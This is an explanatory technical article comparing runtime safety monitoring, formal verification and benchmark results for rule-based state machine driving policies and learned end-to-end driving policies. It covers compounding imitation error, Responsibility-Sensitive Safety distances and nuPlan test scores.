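# Runtime safety monitoring of finite state machine and learned end-to-end driving policies

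## Rule-based driving policies, learned policies and runtime monitors

Runtime safety monitoring means checking an automated system while it operates and stepping in when it looks likely to fail. In automated driving, the monitor checks the driving policy, the part of the software that turns sensor readings into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can write a policy as states and rules (a finite state machine policy), or they can train a neural network on recorded driving until it produces the path itself (a learned end-to-end policy). The two fail in different ways, so a monitor that suits one can miss many of the other's failures. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) tests the same kind of monitor on both, with a state machine driving a simulated car and a learned policy moving a simulated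 robot arm.

### A state machine for stop signs

A finite state machine policy is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of final states and two functions. The transition function δ(m, s) maps the current state m and the current input s to the next state, and the action function α(m, s) maps the same pair to the vehicle's action. If no condition for a change holds, the machine stays in its current state. The paper's example is a car leaving a parking space between two others. It drives forward and left until the gap in front shrinks to a set limit, reverses to the right, and repeats these two moves until it has cleared the car ahead and can straighten up.

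A machine for stop signs needs four states. The figures here are only illustrative.

| State | What the car does | Rule for leaving the state |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Follows the lane at the speed limit | Stop sign on the route within 50 m: go to approach |
| Approach | Brakes towards the stop line | Speed is zero: go to stopped |
| Stopped | Holds the brake | Three seconds have passed and the junction is clear: go to proceed |
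| Proceed | Drives through the junction | Junction is behind the car: go to cruise |

A car at 15 metres per second that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 37.5 metres to stop, so 50 metres leaves some slack. The proceed state keeps the machine from going straight back to approach while the sign is still in view as the car pulls away.

Anyone can check this table by hand. For instance, no rule leads from cruise to proceed, so the machine cannot enter a junction where it has registered a stop sign without stopping first. The weak point is the inputs. A camera and a detector have to supply conditions such as "stop sign within 50 m", and if the detector keeps reporting cross traffic that is not there, the car will wait at the line indefinitely.

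### Learned policies and imitation

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a system end-to-end when training optimises the whole mapping from driving inputs to a final driving action or plan. The inputs may be camera images, laser scans, the car's speed and a route instruction. Early networks such as PilotNet turned a front camera image directly into a steering angle. Newer ones mostly output a path, because other software can inspect a path before a conventional controller follows it. Many also keep some internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map of lanes and objects, though training shapes that structure to serve the final plan.

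Most of these networks learn by imitation. In the simplest form, behavior cloning, engineers record an expert driver and adjust the network until its output for each recorded moment matches what the expert did. The network also needs the route instruction, because the same view of a junction can call for turning left or driving straight on. A network trained this way may stop at stop signs very reliably, but no explicit rule makes it do so. Training reproduced a pattern in the recordings, and engineers cannot inspect the network to find the conditions under which that pattern holds.

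### How small errors compound

A well-known weakness of behavior cloning is that it trains the network on situations the expert encountered, but on the road the network's own actions affect which situations it encounters. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the next camera image shows the lane from a position the expert rarely occupied. The training data offer little guidance for that position, so the next error is likely to be larger.

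*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can compound when a policy is trained to imitate an expert. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at any one step in the situations the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps. If each mistake stayed isolated, the expected number would be Tε. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the policy into an unfamiliar situation, and it then errs at every remaining step. The first mistake can occur at any of T steps, with probability at most ε at each, and leads to at most T mistakes in total, so the expected number is at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number would be 0.1 if mistakes stayed isolated, while the worst-case bound is 10.

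Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches, and the engineers add these examples to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. The problem on a real car is that an imperfect policy has to drive. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) addresses this by collecting such data only from steering networks with a proof of stability.

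The squared bound is a worst case, and practitioners often find that behavior cloning works well. According to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), if the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, enough data drives the error to zero, so no errors compound.

Steering angles vary continuously, however, and the worst-case error is greater for continuous actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where the effect of any single disturbance dies away by itself. The proof constructs two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the expert's recordings. A policy that copies the expert closely enough to score well will destabilise one of them. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic policies that learn from expert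 data alone. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that sample their actions from a learned distribution, can avoid this exponential growth and did better in the simulations. Plain behavior cloning also avoids it if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough.

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (a learned policy built on a model of images and text), on a set of simulated routes called Bench2Drive. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes. Near-collisions were far more common when the model drove than in its training data, so it had seen few examples of how to prevent a collision. Zhong and colleagues think compounding error is the likely cause. Their comparison shows that the model reaches situations its training hardly covered, but not whether a long chain of small errors or a single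 bad decision leads it there. Retraining with an improved form of DAgger raised the success rate by 6.2 percentage points on Bench2Drive, and from 55% to 66% on Fail2Drive, a test with deliberately unfamiliar conditions. The expert used in earlier versions of DAgger also needed improvement, because in about 30% of the moments sampled before a collision, its plan would still have ended in a crash.

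Compounding error also explains why the type of test matters so much. An open-loop test replays recorded driving and measures how close the policy's planned path comes to the recorded one, but the plan never moves the car. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, and its actions change its next input. Open-loop tests take few resources and can use real sensor data, but they cannot reveal compounding error, and they penalize safe paths that differ from the recorded one. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a widely used driving simulator, therefore concludes that a low error on recorded data is necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. Closed-loop results also have problems, since they depend on the simulator's realism, the controller that executes the plan and chance events along the route. As a compromise, some benchmarks score plans on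 real recordings for safety and progress, with other traffic that does not react to the car.

### Most systems lie in between

Few real systems are purely rule-based or purely learned. A state machine needs the positions of signs and other cars, which usually come from a trained network. The Stanford car, for example, used a hand-written state machine as its planner and a neural network, YOLOv8, to detect signs and lights that the simulator did not report directly. From here on, "rule-based driving software" means software with written decision rules and, usually, learned perception.

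Guan and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, in which a network proposes a path and a layer of rules rejects it if it leaves the drivable area, breaks the speed limit or passes too close in time to another vehicle. Waymo, the robotaxi company, pairs its learned driver with a separate checker. Compounding error is mainly a problem of learned planners, but errors in learned perception can affect almost any system on the road.

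### Component failures and system failures

If a detector mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign and the car brakes, that is a component failure, because one identifiable part gave a wrong output. A billboard with a photograph of a stop sign can cause a different kind of failure. The detector reports a stop sign, which is arguably correct, and the state machine goes from cruise to approach to stopped, as written, so the car halts on an open road. Tesla cars have braked for such billboards. Every part met its specification, but the system still failed. Elhafsi and colleagues call a misleading combination of familiar things like this a semantic anomaly.

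A monitor that checks only the detector will not flag the billboard. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) therefore builds its anomaly detector from image sequences that made a whole controller fail, whether or not any single component had erred. Component errors can also be harmless, such as missing a sign on a side street when the car is going straight. The distinction between component errors and system failures is less clear for a learned end-to-end policy, because joint training leaves few separate components and makes faults hard to locate.

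The billboard example also shows the limits of a common term in this field, the out-of-distribution input, meaning an input unlike the data on which a model was trained. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of the term. One is a shift in the data as a whole, as when engineers train a drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly the drone at night. The other concerns where a particular model is competent, since a model can do badly on a rare input even when conditions have not changed. Models also often cope with unfamiliar inputs, so unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error, and a stop sign on a billboard may not even look unfamiliar.

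### What a monitor reads

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the policy during operation and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The system then carries out a fallback, such as braking, switching to a simpler controller or handing over to a person. Guan and colleagues warn that emergency braking raises the risk of rear-end collisions if it triggers too often, and that an over-cautious monitor can leave the car frozen.

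A monitor can only catch problems that show up in its inputs. It may check written requirements, such as the weather, speeds and places engineers designed the system for. It may compare the policy's inputs with the training data, or compare the policy's internal activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, with those from past successes. It may also check outputs for signs such as low confidence or an object that appears and disappears between frames. For a policy that acts over time, outputs also include progress on the task, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a check for momentary inconsistency with a check for progress. With a state machine, a monitor can also read the current state, which, unlike a network's activations, has a plain meaning that a safety engineer can write a rule about.

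*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares runtime monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 test images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach, another checked simple image statistics such as brightness, and a third checked the network's activations. Each caught between a fifth and a quarter of the errors alone, and together they caught about half. The activation monitor raised fewer than half as many false alarms as either of the others, but this advantage disappeared on corrupted images. With mild random noise, the activation monitor caught about an eighth of the errors. The image-statistics monitor caught them all, but only because it rejected almost every image.

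### Measuring a monitor's accuracy

That last result shows why one number is not enough to judge a monitor. The true positive rate is the share of real problems that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of normal cases that trigger one. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real problem. The table gives these measures for the three runway monitors working together, using counts calculated from the proportions that Dario and colleagues report. The last column is a hypothetical case with the same true and false positive rates, in which the network errs on only one image in a hundred.

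| | Runway test | Same rates, rarer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,212 | 10,000 |
| Network wrong, alarm (true positive) | 215 | 48 |
| Network wrong, no alarm (false negative) | 232 | 52 |
| Network right, alarm (false positive) | 688 | 3,859 |
| Network right, no alarm (true negative) | 1,077 | 6,041 |
| True positive rate | 48% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 39% | 39% |
| Precision | 24% | 1.2% |

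The monitors are no worse in the last column, but they raise roughly eighty false alarms for every real one. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give a less extreme example in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. Precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33 when real problems go from half of the cases to a quarter, which is still much more common than serious driving failures are.

Most monitors output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by engineers. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect monitor. ROC-AUC is useful for comparing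 monitors, but it does not account for how rare failures are. Even if a monitor has a high ROC-AUC, most of its alarms can still be false.

Error rates also depend on what counts as one case. Elhafsi and colleagues ran their driving monitor twice a second and counted an anomaly as caught if any check raised an alarm while the anomaly was in view. This is reasonable, since one timely warning may be enough. However, they counted false positives per check, so a 5% false positive rate would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds.

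## What can be guaranteed for each kind of policy before testing

Measuring error rates takes runs that contain failures, and the worst failures are rare. A car that caused one fatal crash per million hours would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million hours without one. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses an argument of this kind to reject mileage as proof of safety. It puts the human rate at about one fatal crash per million hours, so showing that a car matches that rate would take some 30 million miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has driven, but how much it can cover depends heavily on the kind of policy.

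### Checking every transition

Engineers can write requirements for a state machine in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what may happen over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every moment from now on, F p means that p holds at some moment from now on, and p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never happens. For the stop-sign machine, one sensible requirement is that a car that has begun its approach must stop before it drives on:

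G (approach → ((not cruise and not proceed) W stopped))

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard way to check such a formula, which is to check whether the system can ever reach a set of bad states. Here that needs only one extra yes/no variable, "stop owed", which turns on when the machine enters *approach* and off when it enters *stopped*. The bad states are *cruise* and *proceed* with "stop owed" still on.

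The machine has four states, each with a stop owed or not, which gives eight combinations. It starts in cruise with no stop owed. From there, its rules lead only to approach with a stop owed, then to stopped, proceed and back to cruise, all with no stop owed. The machine can therefore reach only four combinations, and neither bad combination is among them, so the requirement holds for runs of any length and any order of inputs.

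Now suppose an engineer adds a rule to handle false detections, so that the controller goes from approach back to cruise if the sign vanishes from the detector's output. The same search now reaches a bad state in two steps and returns the path that leads there (cruise, approach, cruise). On the road, the car would begin to brake, lose the sign behind a parked van and drive on through the junction. A test driver might need many trips to encounter this. A real controller has far more variables, and each extra yes/no variable doubles the number of combinations, but the search remains finite. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) note in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that this kind of check, called model checking, is long established for finite-state control logic.

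Requirements that something must eventually happen are harder to prove. G (approach → F stopped) fails for the original table unless we assume that the brakes work, because the machine stays in approach until the speed is zero. The car that waits forever at the line for nonexistent cross traffic also violates only an "eventually" requirement.

### From requirement to runtime monitor

The "stop owed" variable is already most of a runtime monitor. A few lines of code beside the driving software can update it at every step and raise an alarm if the machine enters a bad state. The monitor is worth adding even after a successful proof, because the proof covers only the table, and a programming error could make the software in the car behave differently.

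A related notation, signal temporal logic, covers measured quantities, so a formula can require the speed to stay at zero for three seconds within two metres of the stop line. A monitor for that formula needs the car's speed and position but no access to the policy's states, so it works just as well on a learned policy. No finite run can disprove a requirement that something "eventually" happens, so engineers have to add a deadline for the monitor to check. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says this approach, known as runtime verification, has difficulty with systems whose behaviour is partly random.

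### What the proof assumes

These guarantees cover only the machine's inputs. "Stop sign within 50 m" means that the detector reported one. If the detector misses a sign, the machine stays in cruise and the car runs the sign, but the requirement is still satisfied because it applies only when a sign is reported. The machine also satisfies the requirement when it stops for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. A monitor that uses the same detector has the same two errors. It could check the detector's reports against a map of stop signs, as long as the map is up to date.

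The proof also assumes that the list of situations is complete. The table has no state for a police officer who waves traffic through, and the search can't detect the omission because it checks only the listed states. A car with no bugs can still crash because its rules are bad. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car's decisions are safe when everything works as designed.

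The table also omits physics. The car starts to brake 50 metres from the sign, which is enough at 15 metres per second. At 18 metres per second, braking at the same comfortable rate takes 54 metres, so the car overruns the line even though every transition was correct. Distance and speed vary continuously, so a proof about them needs equations of motion.

### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, supplies such equations. It is a safety envelope, a formula for safe distances and speeds. It starts from common-sense rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" and turns each into a condition on positions, speeds and accelerations. For one car following another, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car keeps accelerating until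 it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking it guarantees afterwards, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The table works this out for two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead.

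| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before it reacts | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance, now from 21 m/s | 21² / 8 | 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 20² / 16 | 25.0 m |
| Smallest safe gap | | 40.4 m |

The gap is about two seconds of driving at that speed. Comparing stopping distances is enough, because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. The rear car brakes more gently, so once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

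When the gap falls below d, the rear car may take the response time to react. It must then brake by at least b_r until the gap is safe again, and if it is already standing still, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. Every dangerous spell begins at the safe distance, the formula guarantees no collision during it, and the next spell starts from a safe gap again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the rules as formal programs and proves separate theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

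The result depends on the braking rates chosen. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap grows to 45.4 metres, and a car following at 40.4 metres could hit it. Assuming the front car could stop instantly would require 65.4 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because it would prevent normal traffic flow. If the rear car can guarantee braking at 6 m/s², 22 metres is enough. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

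The formula does not depend on how the car chose its speed, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe it as "agnostic to the manner in which it is implemented". Suppose a planned path holds 20 m/s with the front car 30 metres ahead. The formula requires 40.4 metres, so a checker rejects the plan unless it brakes by at least 4 m/s² after half a second. The check is the same whether the plan came from a state machine in cruise or from a network with no states. With several cars nearby, the checker works out the greatest acceleration each one permits and applies the lowest.

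The checker needs to know where the other cars are. A learned end-to-end policy may never output those positions, in which case the checker needs its own perception. If that perception places the front car five metres too far ahead, the checker approves a gap that is five metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately. They propose that at least two independent systems detect every object, and calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. That figure holds only if the systems fail independently, and heavy rain could degrade several sensors at once.

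### Proofs about neural networks

A network has no list of states to search, but it is a fixed calculation once training ends, so verification tools can bound its outputs for a whole range of inputs. Many do this by bound propagation, which passes the input range through the network layer by layer. The resulting range contains every output the network could produce for those inputs, but it may also include outputs the network could not produce.

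A toy network that computes x − x for x between 0 and 1 always outputs 0, but a method that treats the two copies of x separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Cutting the input range into 16 pieces and bounding each one narrows this to ±1/16. Real tools track such relations better, but the nonlinear steps in a network loosen the bounds in the same way, and cutting helps there too. However, the computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into 16 pieces gives over a million combinations to bound, and a camera image has thousands of inputs.

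Verification tools have improved a great deal. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. One set of cases concerns networks with 300 neurons and five inputs that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some image networks in the competition are far larger, with up to 138 million parameters, but the properties checked on images tend to be narrow. For two small vision transformers, the tools had to show that an image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. Another set considers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 15 metres per second covers in less than a millionth of a second.

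A proof about single inputs does not cover a whole drive, because each output affects the next input. Katz and colleagues accounted for this feedback in aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They divided the possible aircraft states into small cells and used a verification tool to find every piece of advice the network could give in each cell. They then assumed the network would give the worst of these each time, and used a model of how the aircraft moves to calculate an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

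### Why cameras are harder

That calculation works because the network has few inputs and equations of motion predict their next values, but no such equation predicts the next camera image. Controllers that receive estimated positions and speeds are relatively easy to verify, according to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), and few studies handle camera images directly. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes the usual workaround of replacing the camera with a learned model that generates an image for each position of the vehicle.

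In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verified a policy that brakes a car for an obstacle using camera images. They replaced the camera with a model that generates images from the car's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each within a set range, so the verifier can cover every combination in those ranges. On a version of the task with colour images, the method resolved more than 80% of the possible starting states, meaning that it either proved a group of states safe or found a path from it to a failure. The share proved safe may therefore be smaller than 80%. The guarantee applies to the real car only as far as the generated images match real ones.

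Ghalan and colleagues verified four small networks that steer a simulated car from one camera at a constant 20 miles per hour. At many positions along a route, they took one image in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun, then blended the two using a weight from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength). This left the verifier with one unknown per position, the weight, instead of thousands of pixels. The verifier divided the weight's range into 16 pieces and calculated how far the steering could drift from its clear-conditions value, averaged over the route. A network passed if the drift was too small to use up the 0.67 metres of room on each side of the car.

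On a highway, the verifier's verdicts matched the simulated drives in all six cases with a disturbance. On a city road with tighter bends, they matched in four of six. In the other two, a network drove safely in fog and at night but did not pass verification, because the verifier allowed the disturbance to change from one position to the next, while in the drives it stayed constant.

In one of the matches, the verdict may have been right for the wrong reason. A network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog. It failed verification because its calculated drift slightly exceeded the limit at a dial setting of 0.41. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that checking the whole dial exposed the failure, but the car drove in full-strength fog, where the calculated drift was only 69% of the limit. Compounding error is one possible explanation, because the verifier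 checked images from fixed positions along the route, and a car that has started to drift gets images from other positions.

The largest of these networks has about 102,000 neurons and only controls steering, whereas Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA vision-language-action model for driving, has 10 billion parameters and plans a 6.4-second path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) describe another obstacle, which more computing power would not remove. Driving requirements are about pedestrians, lanes and right of way, but a network's internal numbers are not labelled in those terms, so it is hard even to state what to prove. Guan and colleagues consider formal verification of end-to-end driving policies much less developed than benchmark testing.

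### Setting an alarm threshold from successful runs

If nobody can prove how a learned policy will behave, it is still possible to guarantee something about the monitor that watches it. Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold for the monitor's score from past successes. With 50 successful runs and a target of at most 5% false alarms, it works as follows:

1. Run the monitor on all 50 runs and keep the highest score from each.
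2. Sort the 50 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 50 + 1 by 0.95, which gives 48.45, and round up to 49.
4. Use the 49th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new run exceeds it.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the first 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks 50th or 51st, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th score as the threshold would raise that probability to 3/51, or 5.9%, which exceeds the 5% target. Meeting a 5% target requires at least 19 successful runs, and meeting a 1% target requires at least 99.

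This figure is an average over all the sets of 50 runs the engineers might have collected, so the false alarm rate for one particular set can be higher. If the scores vary continuously, there is about a 28% chance that the 50 runs produce a threshold with a true false alarm rate above 5%.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. The procedure uses no failed runs, so it cannot bound the share of failures that the monitor misses. A monitor that gave each run a random score would satisfy the guarantee but catch only about 4% of failures. Experiments with real failures are needed to show whether a monitor is useful for detecting them.

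The symmetry argument fails when conditions change. If all 50 runs took place in daylight and the car now drives at night, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking, and the false alarm rate could be anything. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, point out that the argument also fails for successive moments within a run, because they depend on one another.

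If engineers calibrate the threshold on single moments, repeated checks make false alarms add up over a run, as they would with the Stanford driving monitor. Mahato and Ren set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from undisturbed runs of a robot arm, and their best monitor still gave 3.32 warnings per run. Calibrating on the highest score from each run, as in the steps above, avoids this, but only if new runs are about as long as the calibration runs, because a car that drives for twice as long has more chances to exceed the threshold.

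Cao and colleagues avoid the problem with a test that stays valid no matter how often anyone looks at the results. The test checks a barrier certificate, a function that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average as the system moves. If the function starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. But a function learned from data may stop being valid on the road.

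The monitor therefore keeps a running total, like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the function is rising. The total starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 if the function has risen and below 1 if it has fallen. If the certificate is valid, the bets are at best fair, so an alarm set to go off when the total reaches 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 1/20, or 5%, per run, however long the run is. A steady factor of 1.2 would trigger the alarm after 17 steps. The alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system's behaviour. It does not predict a crash, and a sudden failure could happen before the total reaches 20.

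### An untrusted controller with a verified backup

Runtime assurance aims to keep a vehicle safe without proving that its learned policy is safe. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the design for autonomous aircraft. An untrusted controller flies the mission, with a backup controller that is simple enough to verify but usually performs the mission poorly. A switching rule monitors the aircraft's state and hands control to the backup when the aircraft is about to leave its safety envelope, the set of states in which it is allowed to operate. If the rule always switches in time and the backup works from every state in which it takes over, the aircraft stays safe whatever the untrusted controller does.

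Most of the difficulty is in the switching rule. Lazarus and colleagues worked with a simulated six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the motors and opens a parachute, after which the drone cannot return to normal flight. Switching too late lets the drone leave its permitted area, and switching too early ends flights unnecessarily. They trained the rule with a penalty of 1 for leaving the area and an adjustable penalty for opening the parachute, so that a larger second penalty makes the rule switch less readily. They used a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as the drone's velocity, the wind and the distance to the boundary, because a neural network would have been hard to verify. The trained rule did better than one that engineers had designed by hand. Its simple form makes it easier to check, but training with penalties does not prove that it always switches in time.

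A car's simplest backup is to brake, and the following-distance formula can serve as the rule for switching to it. In the earlier example, the backup takes over when the gap falls to 40.4 metres and brakes at 4 m/s² after the response time. This prevents a collision with the car in front whatever the learned policy proposes, provided that the sensors measure the gap and the speeds correctly and the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². It does not prevent a needless stop for a photograph of a stop sign, because stopping on an open road never brings the car too close to the one ahead.

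## Driving tests that compare rule-based and learned policies

A proof can rule out only the failures that someone has specified. To find others, researchers run rule-based and learned policies on the same simulated routes and compare where each fails. Their ranking has shifted since 2023 and depends heavily on what information the simulator gives each policy.

### Simple rules win on nuPlan

The simulator nuPlan takes its scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and each test lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everything nearby, so the test covers planning but not perception. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or follow a simple car-following rule. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, but causing a crash or leaving the road usually cuts it to zero.

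Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran rule-based and learned planners on 1,118 of these scenes. The simplest was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old that follows the centre of the lane and sets the acceleration by

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the safety margin. The exponent δ sets how sharply acceleration falls near the target speed. On an empty road the car accelerates at nearly a. When the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term equals 1 and cancels the acceleration, and the car brakes if the gap is any smaller.

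IDM scored 77 with reacting traffic and 76 with replayed traffic. The best purely learned planner scored 72 and 73, and the others scored between 50 and 59. Dauner and colleagues extended IDM into PDM-Closed, which scored 92 and 93. It runs IDM at five target speeds and three positions within the lane, simulates the 15 resulting paths for four seconds, and drives the one that scores best. If that path leads to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop. Its internal scoring closely resembles nuPlan's, which probably explains some of its lead.

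The learned planners failed much as the theory of compounding error predicts. PDM-Open, a small network that extrapolates a path from the lane centre and the car's own motion, had the best open-loop score, 86 against IDM's 38, but its closed-loop scores were only 54 and 50. In one scene it was extrapolating its own errors after half a second, and it eventually left the road. IDM stayed on the road throughout that scene, but it chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score.

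Dauner and colleagues also combined the two kinds of planner by letting a network correct the path from the rule-based PDM-Closed. When the network corrected the whole path, the closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58. The score stayed at 92 when the network corrected only the part beyond two seconds, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds.

### Rare situations defeat both kinds

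PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so its near-perfect score on nuPlan reflects the benchmark's limits as much as the planner's ability. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built a harder test, interPlan, by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight situations, including construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. The learned planners they tested had trained only on ordinary nuPlan scenes.

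The last three columns of the table cover only the 30 lane-change scenes. MOBIL is a rule for deciding when a lane change is safe.

| Planner | Kind | nuPlan | interPlan | Reached goal lane | Stayed on road | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| IDM + MOBIL | Rules | 75 | 31 | 52% | 93% | 80% |
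| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 33% | 60% | 93% |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 40% | 60% | 43% |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 30% | 30% | 87% |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 17% | 73% | 67% |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 30% | 30% | 47% |

The rule-based planners that only follow a lane never crashed in these scenes, partly because they never attempted anything difficult, but they also never reached their goal. They still scored about 62 because the score gives credit for safe and comfortable driving even in the wrong lane. Adding MOBIL got the car to the goal lane about half the time but led to collisions, some because the rule wrongly predicted that cars approaching from behind would brake. The learned planners attempted more and often hit something or left the road, though GC-PGP tended to stop and get stuck.

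At accident sites, every planner scored zero except DTPP, which scored 18. PDM-Closed stopped behind the wrecked cars. With jaywalkers, PDM-Closed scored 48 and IDM scored 66, because PDM-Closed looked only two seconds ahead when choosing a speed. In two scenes this left it no room to stop, and in another it swerved around the pedestrians at speed instead of waiting. Each situation had only ten scenes, so a single scene can change these scores by ten points.

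Hallgarten and colleagues also had a language model choose a manoeuvre once a second, such as "merge left", and had PDM-Closed carry it out. The best version raised the interPlan score from 42 to 53 and reached the goal lane 43% of the time, but its collision-free share fell from 100% to 87%. It also tended to switch between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck behind the obstacle.

### Learned planners catch up on nuPlan and NAVSIM

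By 2026 a learned planner had outscored rule-based planners on nuPlan. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a network that learned by trial and error in up to 196,608 simulated scenes at once, rather than by copying human drivers. The training reward penalised crashes and encouraged safe, legal and comfortable progress. DriveRL averages 93.57 over three nuPlan test sets, each run with replayed and with reacting traffic, and beats earlier methods in all six settings. PDM-Closed's scores of 92 and 93 come from only one of those test sets, so comparing them with DriveRL's average does not show the size of the gap.

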